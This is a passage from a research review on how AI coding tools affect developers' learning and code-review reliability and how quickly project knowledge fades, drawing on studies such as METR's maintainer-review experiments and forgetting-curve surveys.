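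Beginners showed a similar pattern in a study at the University of New South Wales. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had 59 computer science students write three short programs in C, using either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results of 55.

| Measure | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
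| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code that students considered their own | 45% | 81% |

The gap in recall was almost the same after two days as on the first day, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. But recall is not quite the same as understanding, since a developer who has to look up a command may still notice that a program is wrong.

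*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026), a large study, found no such loss. AI improved students' work, and their understanding of the concepts did not differ significantly from that of students with traditional resources. The effect of AI on learning may depend on the task, the assistant and the test, but in both student studies, students with AI handed in better work without having learned more.

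A newcomer can end up in the same position on a real project. With an AI agent, the payroll newcomer might raise the night rate in her first week without learning that the calculator has to round overtime first. Her change is correct and the hospitals can use it, but if another agent later swaps the two steps, she may not notice anything wrong. AI has helped her make a change sooner without giving her the knowledge to judge the next one.

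### Asking for explanations

People can also use AI to understand code they did not write. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most of the participants by how they used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
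| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, weighted by group size, which is roughly what people without AI scored. The other twelve averaged about 33%. On these figures, the AI group's low average came entirely from people who had left the thinking to the assistant.

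That is encouraging for anyone who wants to use AI and still learn, but the participants chose their own approach. Curious or able developers may have asked more questions and might have done well anyway. The groups are also far too small to rank, with the 86% coming from two people. A proper test would tell a random half of the AI users to ask for explanations.

In the survey and interviews for *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024), developers appreciated that AI helped them learn new skills faster. But they felt they could end up with a superficial understanding of a new technology if they used AI to build it into their product.

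Getting a useful explanation may require some project knowledge. *LACY* (2026), a paper on guided tours of a codebase, cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which experienced contributors using AI tools gave expert-level insights 70% of the time, compared with 48% for less experienced participants. The figures do not measure how much the AI helped either group, because the experienced contributors would presumably have been ahead without it.

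*LACY* also points out that most AI onboarding tools respond only when asked a question. The payroll newcomer won't ask about the tax function if its rounding doesn't seem odd to her. A guided tour could explain the rounding anyway, if whoever prepared the tour knew that it mattered. But according to *LACY*, nobody had published a study of how well such tours fit into companies' onboarding.

### When a finished change proves less

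A maintainer can no longer assume that two newcomers who submit equally good changes know the same amount. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about competitive programmers, some of whom use AI to replace practice and others to support it. Yao followed 10,419 users of an online practice site from 2018 to 2025 and compared them with entrants to two major competitions that ban AI. The patterns were consistent with the competitions admitting those who had used AI to support practice and excluding those who had used it to replace practice. The study was observational, so other differences between the two kinds of user could have contributed.

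In *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor. They analysed 15 discussions from the mentors' mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. They found that AI had made onboarding, coordination and the first round of review easier, but mentors could no longer treat a completed starter task as evidence that a newcomer understood the project.

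One mentor chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant could not use Git, the program that most projects use to record changes. Another used to learn how newcomers were thinking from their questions, which made reviewing easier. When some of them stopped asking, the mentor became more guarded. Mentors spent more time checking what people knew, and one organisation left the programme because the work had become too much.

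Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers, and mentors with complaints may be more likely to write to a mailing list, so their study cannot establish how many newcomers submit work they do not understand. It does suggest that time to a first pull request is now a less reliable sign of ramp-up than it was when newcomers had to write the code themselves.

Some of the organisations banned AI for certain kinds of work, but mentors found it nearly impossible to tell who had used it. Others allowed it as long as contributors could explain their changes. Mentors can check this by asking, and newcomers also learn from the conversation. *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a similar approach at the University of Manchester, where junior research software engineers never work on a project alone. Senior colleagues review their code,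 including code written with AI, and point out problems the juniors might miss.

However, written explanations are easy to fake. One Google Summer of Code mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and received an answer written by AI. Another mentor's organisation now meets applicants in person more often, which takes more time.

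## Does judging a change take less project knowledge than writing it?

Judging a change takes far less time than writing one, but judging it reliably probably takes much of the same project knowledge. In a small experiment at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, skilled outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix an issue. They took about twice as long as maintainers to judge a fix, but their judgements were much less consistent.

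### Fixing issues in unfamiliar code

METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, then works out the length of task an AI system can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method. Most of the human times come from contractors, who have the right general skills but do not know the background to the task.

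The researchers also ran a side experiment with real work. They took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories, split one in two, and recorded how long the maintainers needed for each. Contractors attempted four of the resulting six issues, and maintainers scored their fixes as if reviewing pull requests. A fix scored 1 if it was ready to merge, 0.75 if it had only small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

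| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step that crashed because a file was missing | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| A correction to a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

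Altogether the maintainers spent 35 minutes and the contractors almost six hours. The contractor who worked on the statistical calculation had still not produced a fix that METR could merge, so the true ratio for that issue is probably higher. (On the split issue, the contractor worked on a slightly different version.)

The last issue is the most striking, because writing simple comments takes very little programming skill. It does require knowing what the file does, which a maintainer already knows but a contractor has to learn by reading the file and perhaps several others. Three AI models from 2024 attempted this issue about 30 times in total and never completed it.

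Some of what the contractors lacked was general knowledge that they could also use in other projects. Some had to ask what DVC was (a tool the repository used) or needed reminding what bootstrapping was (a way of estimating uncertainty by resampling data). The AI models, by contrast, knew the tools and techniques but struggled with the wider context of the code.

The maintainers also had an advantage unrelated to their knowledge of the code, because they were doing their ordinary work while the contractors had to get used to the experiment. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts at METR's other tasks and found that, on short tasks, contractors spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. A maintainer may also have known the cause of a problem before starting to time the work, perhaps from having written the code.

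### Scoring fixes instead of writing them

Both groups also scored the AI models' solutions. Contractors took 8 minutes per solution on average and maintainers took 3.5, a ratio of about 2.3.

This means the contractors saved much more time than the maintainers by judging a fix instead of writing one. A contractor who would need 69 to 113 minutes to fix an issue could judge someone else's fix in 8 minutes. A maintainer who could fix it in 5 minutes would save only a minute and a half, and would lose time if the AI needed two attempts. People who know little about a project therefore have the most to gain from letting an AI agent write the code.

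The contractors' judgement was also the least reliable. Their scores correlated with each other at only 50 to 60%, compared with 88 to 91% for the maintainers. Their lack of project knowledge affected the reliability of their judgement more than the time they took.

For example, suppose an AI agent speeds up the payroll system's nightly job by recalculating one month of pay instead of three. Two maintainers would both give the change a 0 because they know that wards often correct their hours late. One contractor might give it a 1 because the code is tidy and runs faster. Another might give it 0.25 and ask for a clearer function name. Either contractor could score the change in eight minutes without learning about the late corrections.

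A reviewer can give a score at any point, but someone writing a fix who misunderstands the code will often run into errors and have to keep learning until the program works. The contractors took over an hour longer than the maintainers to write each fix, so they can hardly have learned as much about the code in an eight-minute review. This explanation is an inference, because Kwa and colleagues did not test why the contractors disagreed.

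Repetition may also have shortened the review times. The three models made 107 attempts at the six issues, so anyone who scored many of them would have seen the same issue repeatedly. An occasional reviewer with thirty pull requests on different subjects would not have this advantage.

Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can be, because two reviewers who give different scores cannot both be right, though reviewers who agree can still be wrong. If two equally good reviewers make unrelated errors, each one's correlation with the correct scores is the square root of their correlation with each other. On that assumption, the contractors' scores would correlate with the correct ones at 0.71 to 0.77, and the maintainers' at 0.94 to 0.95.

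The maintainers' real accuracy could be lower, because colleagues who work on the same code may miss the same problems, which would make them agree more often without being right more often. Even people who know a project approve a lot of faulty code. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research on Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that reviewers approved.

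The experiment is also very small. It covers six issues from one repository, and the maintainers had fixed most of them in 20 minutes or less. Every AI solution to three of the issues scored 0, so the scores varied mainly on the other three. The consistency figures could easily differ in another project. Still, the gap between the two groups is large, and the experiment is one of the few direct comparisons of how people with and without project knowledge judge the work of AI systems.

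### Does the slowdown shrink on longer tasks?

Because contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, an AI system that can do a task that takes a contractor 50 minutes might be able to do only what takes a maintainer 3 to 10 minutes. One essay on the paper used this to argue that AI systems were further from replacing experienced developers than METR's headline figures suggested.

A commenter replied that the ratio came from applying months of accumulated knowledge to very short tasks. If a task takes a month for someone who already knows the project, a person who first has to learn the background might need two months, or perhaps six in a particularly difficult field, but not 5 to 18 months. The commenter thought knowing the project would make someone two to four times as fast on tasks of that length, and might make almost no difference on some.

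The essay's author agreed that the difference should shrink as tasks get longer, and that forecasts about long tasks should perhaps leave the ratio out. But the author still thought the difference should count heavily against results on tasks of around an hour. People may not have time to learn much about a project in a task that short, so the advantage of already knowing it might not start to shrink until tasks are longer. The author wanted more measurements, on more kinds of problem and a wider range of task lengths.

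METR's own figures give the commenter some support. The contractors' extra time was similar on all four issues, between 64 and 93 minutes, although one issue took a maintainer four times as long as the others. This looks more like a fixed delay of about 80 minutes for getting to know the code than a constant multiple of the maintainer's time.

The two readings imply very different times for longer work. One of the six issues took a maintainer almost four hours (235 minutes). If a contractor always needs 80 minutes more than a maintainer, this issue would take a contractor a little over five hours, about 1.3 times as long. If a contractor needs 5 to 18 times as long, it would take between 20 and 70 hours. Kwa and colleagues have no contractor time for this issue, though it would have been the best test of the argument.

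The extra time a newcomer needs is unlikely to be fixed, since larger tasks usually involve more of the project. In the commenter's example, a newcomer spends one to five extra months on a month-long task, not 80 minutes. The extra time probably grows more slowly than the task does.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now advises readers to interpret a two-hour task, for example, as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, rather than for someone who already knows the code.

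Reviews are short, so an occasional reviewer has less work over which to spread her learning time than she would in a longer task. She could spread that time over many reviews by doing them together. If she needed 80 minutes to learn the pay calculator and then reviewed thirty changes to it, the learning would add less than three minutes to each review. If the thirty changes were spread over ten components, she might need most of 80 minutes for each component, plus time to relearn anything she had forgotten by her next visit. These numbers are only an illustration, because the 80 minutes come from people who were writing code.

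### What reviewers need to understand

Most research on code review predates AI agents and concerns people who review their colleagues' work. Researchers who interviewed and surveyed developers at Microsoft for a study published in 2013 found that the main difficulty in reviewing was understanding the change. Of the 873 programmers who answered the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed.

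How much a reviewer needs to understand depends on the purpose of the review. The programmers thought that finding defects required the most understanding, followed by suggesting a better solution, and that improving style required less. This may be why reviewers comment on style so often. In a sample of 570 review comments from Microsoft, 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code, while 14% pointed out defects, most of them simple mistakes in logic. A reviewer who doesn't know the payroll system can still object to a confusing variable name, but may not notice that the change would make the system underpay night staff.

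In *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review*, Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues (2018) took 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question, from the open-source projects OpenStack, Android and Qt, and grouped them by what the reviewer wanted to know. Reviewers most often asked whether an alternative solution would work. They also frequently checked that they had understood the change, or asked why the author had made it. Less often, they asked about the surrounding code, whether part of the change was necessary, or whether someone with specialist knowledge could help. They asked least often about splitting a change into smaller ones.

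Most of these questions involve project knowledge. To judge an alternative, a reviewer has to know what the rest of the code allows. Questions about why the author made a change concern design rationale, and questions about the surrounding code often concern runtime behaviour. The reviewers asked these questions even though they could have read the whole codebase.

Experienced reviewers also know when to refer a question to someone else. Pascarella and colleagues interviewed four of them, each with at least 100 reviews in their project, and one said that reviewers who could not agree always asked the maintainers of the relevant part of the system. An occasional reviewer could do the same if the project still has someone who knows that part and the reviewer knows who that is.

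Answers usually took several hours, and about 18% of the discussions never got one. An AI agent can reply within seconds to questions about its change, which should help reviewers who want to check their understanding, but it may lack information about the reasons behind the older code. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers 327 studies published up to 2025, concludes that AI models often work without a project's history and architectural constraints.

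Pascarella and colleagues could count only the questions that reviewers asked. A reviewer who knew too little to see a problem could have approved a faulty change without asking anything.

### Do people who know the files review them better?

The strongest evidence that familiarity helps comes from a 2015 study of five Microsoft products. The researchers trained a program to recognise useful review comments and ran it on about 1.5 million comments. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32 to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65 to 71% when they had reviewed it before. The share rose until about the fifth review, then levelled off at 70 to 80%.

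Having changed a file before helped less, adding between 1 and 11 percentage points depending on the product, and changing it ten times helped no more than changing it once. New hires' comments were least useful in their first three months, and on four of the five products they improved until about the end of the first year. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites this research for the estimate that developers can take up to a year to become effective at reviewing code in a new workplace.

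Five reviews is surprisingly few, given that developers need years to become fluent in a project's central tasks. If this holds, occasional reviewers could become useful on one component fairly quickly by returning to it repeatedly. But the measure probably underrates unfamiliar reviewers. The program relied heavily on whether the author changed the code within one line of the comment, and comments that asked questions were more likely to count as not useful. A first-time reviewer who sensibly asked how something worked would therefore score badly. Authors may also stop inviting unhelpful reviewers, so those who reach a fifth review could have been better from the start.

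Later research by Turzo and Bosu did not find the same benefit. A reviewer's experience of writing or reviewing the files had no significant association with how useful the review was, while general coding experience had a positive one. It is therefore uncertain how much familiarity with a particular file improves a reviewer's comments. Neither study measured whether the reviewer was right to accept the change, which is what an occasional reviewer has to decide.

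Another check is how often reviewers refer to code that the change does not touch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 comments that people had left on AI agents' pull requests in 2,034 GitHub repositories. In one case, an agent had changed some documentation, and the reviewer recommended a different function, defined in a file outside the pull request. The agent's text was not wrong, but the reviewer knew that the other function was more commonly used.

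Only 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change in this way. The automatic method missed about four in ten such references and produced some false matches, so the true share is perhaps 9 or 10%. The odds of such a comment rose by about 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files, though the rise was clearest between small and medium-sized repositories. Comments on people's pull requests followed a similar pattern, and there was no robust evidence that agents needed more such comments in large repositories than people did.

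The 10% share is a poor measure of how much project knowledge reviewers need, so it does not show that most reviewing can be done from the change alone. A reviewer can use project knowledge without naming a function, for instance by writing that payslips never show negative hours. The share also misses cases where reviewers did not know that a suitable function already existed, because they left no comment about it.

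Farrag also expected people with an established role in a repository to name outside code more often than other reviewers, but they did not. GitHub's role labels are a rough guide to what someone knows, so this is only weak evidence that outsiders can do equally well. An outsider can also find a function by searching for it, and naming it does not prove it is the right one to use.

Experiments in which people review real code they don't know are still small. *CG-Diff* (2026) tested a way of organising changes around which functions call each other, with seven participants who had never seen the codebases. According to the paper, its findings may apply more to unfamiliar code than to ordinary reviews, because a short description of a change cannot replace the knowledge that regular reviewers build up. The participants' unfamiliarity with the code makes them unusually similar to an occasional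 reviewer seeing a project for the first time, but the study had no experienced maintainers to compare them with.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

Automated tests could make up for some of what an occasional reviewer does not know. If the payroll system has a test for overtime at night, the test will fail when an agent swaps the order of the rounding and the night rate, even if the reviewer understands neither. But many changes that pass their tests still don't meet the maintainers' standards.

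In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, written by the AI models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The patches addressed 95 issues from the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR took the issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to decide whether a model has solved a problem. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, and were not told who had written each patch.

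The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among the maintainers. To make this adjustment, METR compared the AI patches with human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human patches.

METR's averages imply that the maintainers would have merged about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests. Such a patch was nearly 60% as likely to be accepted as a human one. The comparison is unfair to the models, because they had a single attempt, while the human authors had usually been able to revise their work after feedback.

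The maintainers chose one of three main reasons when they rejected a patch. METR did not record whether each rejection required project knowledge, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Reason for rejection | What METR included | What a reviewer would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The patch has bugs or does not solve the problem | What the software is supposed to do, which may require knowledge of its subject |
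| Breaks other code | The patch causes faults elsewhere in the project | Low-level design, and which parts depend on the changed code |
| Code quality | The code is wordy, badly styled or does not follow the project's standards | Very little for wordy code; the project's conventions for the rest |

An outsider would probably have the most trouble with patches that break other code, because the patch itself may look fine and the tests had already missed the fault. Bugs in the core functionality vary more in how much project knowledge it takes to spot them. A good programmer could notice that a function crashes on an empty list, but would need to know the current parental leave rules to notice that it uses last year's.

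Code quality problems vary the most in how much project knowledge it takes to spot them. Anyone can see that a patch repeats itself, and a project can write down its naming rules or check them automatically. An outsider would find it harder to recognise that a patch uses an approach the project has been trying to abandon. METR's results do not separate these cases, so they cannot show what share of the rejections an outsider would have missed.

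The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more that were rejected only for their quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models. Better models may therefore leave reviewers fewer obvious failures to find, but these five did not shift steadily towards problems that only a maintainer would notice.

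An earlier study suggests that larger changes are harder to get completely right. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks whose human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. The model's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff found none of the patches they reviewed ready to merge. The faults they looked for included missing tests, missing documentation and poor formatting, which an outsider with a checklist could often find.

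Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the share of acceptable patches has probably risen since. The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers looked at old versions of their projects, could not run the usual automated checks, and were told to ignore missing tests.

Maintainers' judgement also calls for caution, since they would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their own projects had once merged. Most of these disagreements seem to have been about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being ready. People who know a project well may agree more easily on how good a change is than on whether to accept it.

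## How quickly does project knowledge fade or go out of date?

Developers' project knowledge fades as they forget it and goes out of date as the project changes. On the best available estimate, someone who edited a file on a single day feels only about 25% familiar with it three months later. Code disappears more slowly, and in a large sample of open-source projects, roughly 6% of lines would be gone after the same three months. Both figures are rough and come mainly from code that people wrote themselves.

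### How fast do developers forget a file?

Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Remember This Source Code?*, invited 722 developers from ten GitHub projects to take a survey and used 60 of the 78 replies. Each developer chose a file they had worked on and, without opening it, rated how well they knew it from 1 (barely its purpose) to 9 (its purpose, use and structure). The researchers treated the ratings as percentages, so a 5 meant 50%. They also asked how long the file was and when the developer had last edited it, and excluded people whose answers were far off.

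To turn the ratings into a rate of forgetting, they used a formula from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied memory in the 1880s:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is the share of knowledge about a file that a developer retains, t is the number of days since they last worked on it, and S is their memory strength, also in days. Developers with a higher S forget more slowly. Someone who feels 50% familiar with a file after 45 days has an S of −45/ln(0.5), or about 65. The researchers calculated S for each developer and took the median.

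The median was also 65 for the 27 developers who had committed changes to their file on only one day. Krüger and colleagues consider this the best estimate, because the other developers had refreshed their memory by returning to the file. The table shows what this estimate implies for three gaps, alongside two other values from the study.

| Memory strength (S) | Where it comes from | After a week | After 30 days | After 90 days |
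|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | Developers' own guesses of how long they take to forget half a file | 85% | 50% | 12% |
| 65 days | Developers who had changed the file on one day | 90% | 63% | 25% |
| 90 days | All 60 developers | 93% | 72% | 37% |

An engineer who opens the payroll project every second month would retain about 40% between visits if she forgot at the middle rate.

Developers who had returned to a file many times often stayed much more familiar with it than this. The number of days on which someone had changed the file correlated with familiarity at 0.67. One developer who had worked on a file on 11 days still rated their familiarity at 80% after 299 days, when the formula with an S of 65 predicts 1%. Ownership, measured as the share of the file's current lines that the developer had been the last to edit, correlated with familiarity at 0.55.

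The formula assumes that everyone knew the whole file on the day they last edited it. Someone who fixed one line may never have known the rest, but the formula treats that missing knowledge as forgotten. People could therefore forget more slowly than the formula estimates. Still, familiarity did fall with time among people who had edited the file on only one day. The two who rated their familiarity at 80% had made their change nine days earlier on average, and the four at 10% about 206 days earlier.

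### Feeling unfamiliar and being wrong

Familiarity ratings also measure only how familiar the code feels to developers. In *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, Krüger and Hebig tested what developers could actually remember. They interviewed 17 experienced developers about systems they had worked on, asked them to answer questions from memory, and then went through the code with them to check the answers.

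The developers answered about 80% of the questions correctly. Their answers were not significantly worse for code they had last edited longer ago. Their ratings of their own knowledge did not correlate significantly with their scores, and eight developers lowered their ratings during the interview, some because the questions had made them notice gaps.

This is a reason to doubt the forgetting curve, but not a strong one. With 17 people, the study could have detected only a strong link between ratings and scores. Most of the systems were small, and eight had a single active developer, who probably knew the code much better than someone who had changed one file once. The curve may describe casual contributors fairly well but greatly exaggerate how much a main developer forgets.

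It is also unclear how much forgetting harms the code. *Breaks and Code Quality* (2023), a plan for a study of this question, found no earlier research on whether code quality changes after a developer takes a break.

### Estimating what a developer knows

Researchers have tried to infer from work records who still understands a piece of code. In 2007, Thomas Fritz and colleagues questioned 19 Java developers about files they had worked on regularly or recently, and found that developers tended to know a file better if they worked on it regularly.

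Fritz and colleagues later developed a score called *Degree-of-Knowledge*, which a program calculates for each developer and each piece of code. It combines authorship, taken from the project's history, with interaction, meaning what the developer opens and edits while working. A developer who often reads a function but never changes it gets some credit. When they tested the score with professional developers, writing the first version of the code had the largest effect.

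Counting commits may be good enough for finding an expert. *Identifying Source Code File Experts* (2022) cites a comparison in which commit counts identified a file's maintainers about as well as two more elaborate measures of authorship. But a commit count never goes down, so a developer who made fifty changes to a file and then spent four years on another project would still look like an expert. Krüger and colleagues likewise knew of no allowance for forgetting in Fritz and colleagues' model.

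### Picking up work after a short break

After a shorter gap, a programmer may still know the project well but have lost track of what she was doing. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions by 85 programmers. They counted a new session whenever someone returned after at least 15 minutes of inactivity, and measured the time from then until the first edit.

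Programmers made an edit within a minute in only 10% of sessions and took more than half an hour in about 30%. They may have spent some of that time debugging or thinking about a new task rather than remembering, so Parnin and Rugaber treat their figures as an upper limit on the time needed to resume work.

The recordings also show what people looked at first. In the data with enough detail, programmers went straight back to the last function they had edited and continued there in only 7.5% of sessions. They usually visited other places in the code first, seven on average. In the rest of the data, they checked a list of tasks and a list of errors and warnings in 9% of sessions each, and the history of earlier changes in 4%.

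According to the blog post *Programmer Interrupted*, some programmers may prepare for an interruption by deliberately leaving an error in the code, so that it will not compile until they have dealt with the unfinished part. They look at a list of their own recent changes only as a last resort, because it can be cumbersome to read.

For *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (2010), Parnin and DeLine surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. They then tested two automatic summaries of a programmer's recent activity in a laboratory. With either summary, people completed their interrupted tasks at twice the rate of people who had only notes. Such a summary can remind someone of a plan they had an hour ago. It would probably help less after two months, when they may no longer recognise the code it refers to, but the experiment did not test this.

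### How fast does the code change?

A developer's knowledge of a project gradually goes out of date as the code changes, even if they forget nothing. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Half the lines were gone within 3.0 years. If a line also counts as gone when someone moves it to another file or rewrites it, the figure falls to 1.3 years.

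Both numbers are useful because they correspond to different losses. A developer returning to the pay calculator still knows what a line does if a colleague has only renamed a variable in it, but not if the colleague has rewritten it to use another night rate. Her knowledge should go out of date at a rate somewhere between the two numbers.

If lines disappear at a constant rate, a median lifespan of 3.0 years means that about 6% are gone within three months, and a median of 1.3 years means about 12%. The method missed roughly one deletion in four, so the 6% figure is probably somewhat too low. But young lines are the most likely to be deleted. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) cites earlier research that found this pattern in all 89 long-lived projects it studied, with a median lifespan of about 2.4 years. A developer's knowledge of old code should therefore stay accurate for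 longer than her knowledge of code written last month.

Projects also remove code at very different rates. Gurov estimated that those near the top of the range removed it 12.5 times as fast as those near the bottom, so an average rate is a poor estimate for any particular project.

Someone who edited a file once loses about 75% of their familiarity with it to forgetting in three months, clearly more than they lose to changes in the code. A main developer may forget more slowly. The one who still felt 80% familiar after 299 days would, by the same formula, have lost only about 6% in three months, no more than the code itself lost.

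A small share of changed lines can also affect a large share of files. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed the code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. The table shows how much of that code had changed by the end, with each pull request counted equally.

| Unit | Written by people | Written by supervised AI tools such as Copilot | Written by Devin, a more autonomous AI agent |
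|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 34.5% | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Blocks of adjacent lines | 44.8% | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Files | 88.2% | 81.3% | 91.5% |

Somebody had just been working on these files, so they probably changed more often than the rest of the project. But a developer returning to such files after half a year should expect almost every one to have changed in some way.

Outdated knowledge may do more damage than forgotten knowledge. Suppose the payroll reviewer remembers that the bank component rejects payments to closed accounts, but doesn't know that an agent removed that check three weeks ago. She therefore approves a change that removes the same check from the pay calculator. If she had forgotten about the bank component's check, she might have looked for it.

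### Does code from AI agents change faster?

Studies disagree about this, partly because they measure it differently. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalysed the same pull requests in 88 ways. Whichever method was used, code from supervised tools generally lasted longer than human code in the same projects. The paper found no reliable difference for Devin.

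In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no significant difference between agents' and humans' lines in how soon someone changed or removed them, but the reasons for the changes differed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the humans' lines. A reviewer returning to an agent's code may therefore remember how it worked before a bug was fixed.

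These studies don't show what happens when agents write most of a project. In Xia and Miller's sample, the average project had about 2,270 commits, of which only about 170 named an AI tool as co-author. The true share may be higher, because people don't always record that they used AI. Rahman and colleagues followed pull requests from before August 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then.

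The lifespan of a line also doesn't account for how much new code is added. Suppose the payroll system has 100,000 lines, and an agent adds 20,000 in the two months between the reviewer's visits. Even if every old line survives unchanged, one sixth of the code is new to the reviewer. Whether agents speed projects up this much is uncertain. Xia and Miller cite a study of 807 projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor, in which development sped up only temporarily.

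It also matters who makes the changes. If Tom's colleague Ana rewrites the tax code, she at least knows the new version, but perhaps nobody does if an agent rewrites it. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the later changes to lines that agents had written, while Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of them. In either case, a substantial part of the code may change without anyone learning it by writing it.

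### Which knowledge lasts longest?

Someone would probably remember the main components of the payroll system long after forgetting how the calculator rounds overtime, and Krüger and Hebig's interviews offer some support for this. Developers answered each question about architecture correctly at least 79% of the time, compared with 55 to 75% for questions about details of individual functions, such as what data they need. They were also good at recalling what a file was for.

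However, developers did worse on the details whether they had edited the code recently or long ago. They may never have memorised the details, since they can look up what data a function needs. They also tended to remember what they considered important, and all 17 thought it important to be able to draw the architecture from memory. The interviews therefore show that developers know the architecture better, but not that they forget it more slowly.

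Evidence on the product domain and conventions is thinner. Krüger and Hebig cite a study by Kang and Hahn in which knowledge of the subject and technologies lasted well, while knowledge of working methods faded. If a project's conventions behave like working methods, people may forget them faster than the domain. The comparison is loose, and Krüger and colleagues point out that Kang and Hahn used artificial project data.

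The studies above measured lines of code, so how long each kind of knowledge stays true is mostly conjecture. Architecture probably changes less often than detail, since replacing a component takes more work than editing a function. But when it does change, a lot of knowledge may become outdated at once. In Gurov's data, 45% of deleted lines were removed when someone deleted the whole file. AI agents could make such large replacements easier and therefore more common.

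Domain knowledge and conventions can go out of date without any change to the code, so a reviewer who reads only the code would not notice. A new union agreement makes the old rules on night shifts wrong on the day it takes effect, and a team can abolish its three-day freeze before payday in one meeting.

### People who only reviewed the code

Krüger and colleagues surveyed people about files they had changed themselves, and did not record whether anyone had reviewed changes to those files. Someone who has only reviewed a file probably knew less about it to begin with, because they wrote none of it. The same may be true of a developer who had an AI agent write the change, since students who used ChatGPT recalled less of their programs from the start.

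Krüger and colleagues also asked developers in the survey how closely they followed other people's changes to their files, and the answers had practically no correlation with familiarity (0.04). This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep up by reading notifications, but the researchers suspect that some participants had only glanced at the changes, and they would have expected actual reviewing to help.

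Reviewing code seems to teach people about it, since reviewers at Microsoft made useful comments more often on files they had reviewed before. *Should I Bug You?* (2018) cites a proposal to count reviews as well as authorship when estimating who knows a piece of code.

If a reviewer learned 40% of what the author knew and forgot it as fast as someone who had edited the code once, that share would fall to about 10% after three months. The 40% is invented, and nobody has measured how fast reviewers forget. Reviewing the same files again might slow forgetting, as editing them again seems to.

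## Which parts of the ramp-up must an occasional reviewer repeat?

An occasional reviewer probably has to learn low-level design and design rationale anew for almost every change. She needs to refresh her knowledge of conventions and colleagues at each visit, and she can learn most of the rest once. This is an inference from studies of newcomers, contractors, regular reviewers and developers returning to their own code, none of which followed anyone who judged an AI agent's work at intervals.

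How often an occasional reviewer has to learn something depends on whether she needs it to judge a change, whether it lasts from one review to the next, and whether someone else could supply it at the time.

### What she can learn once

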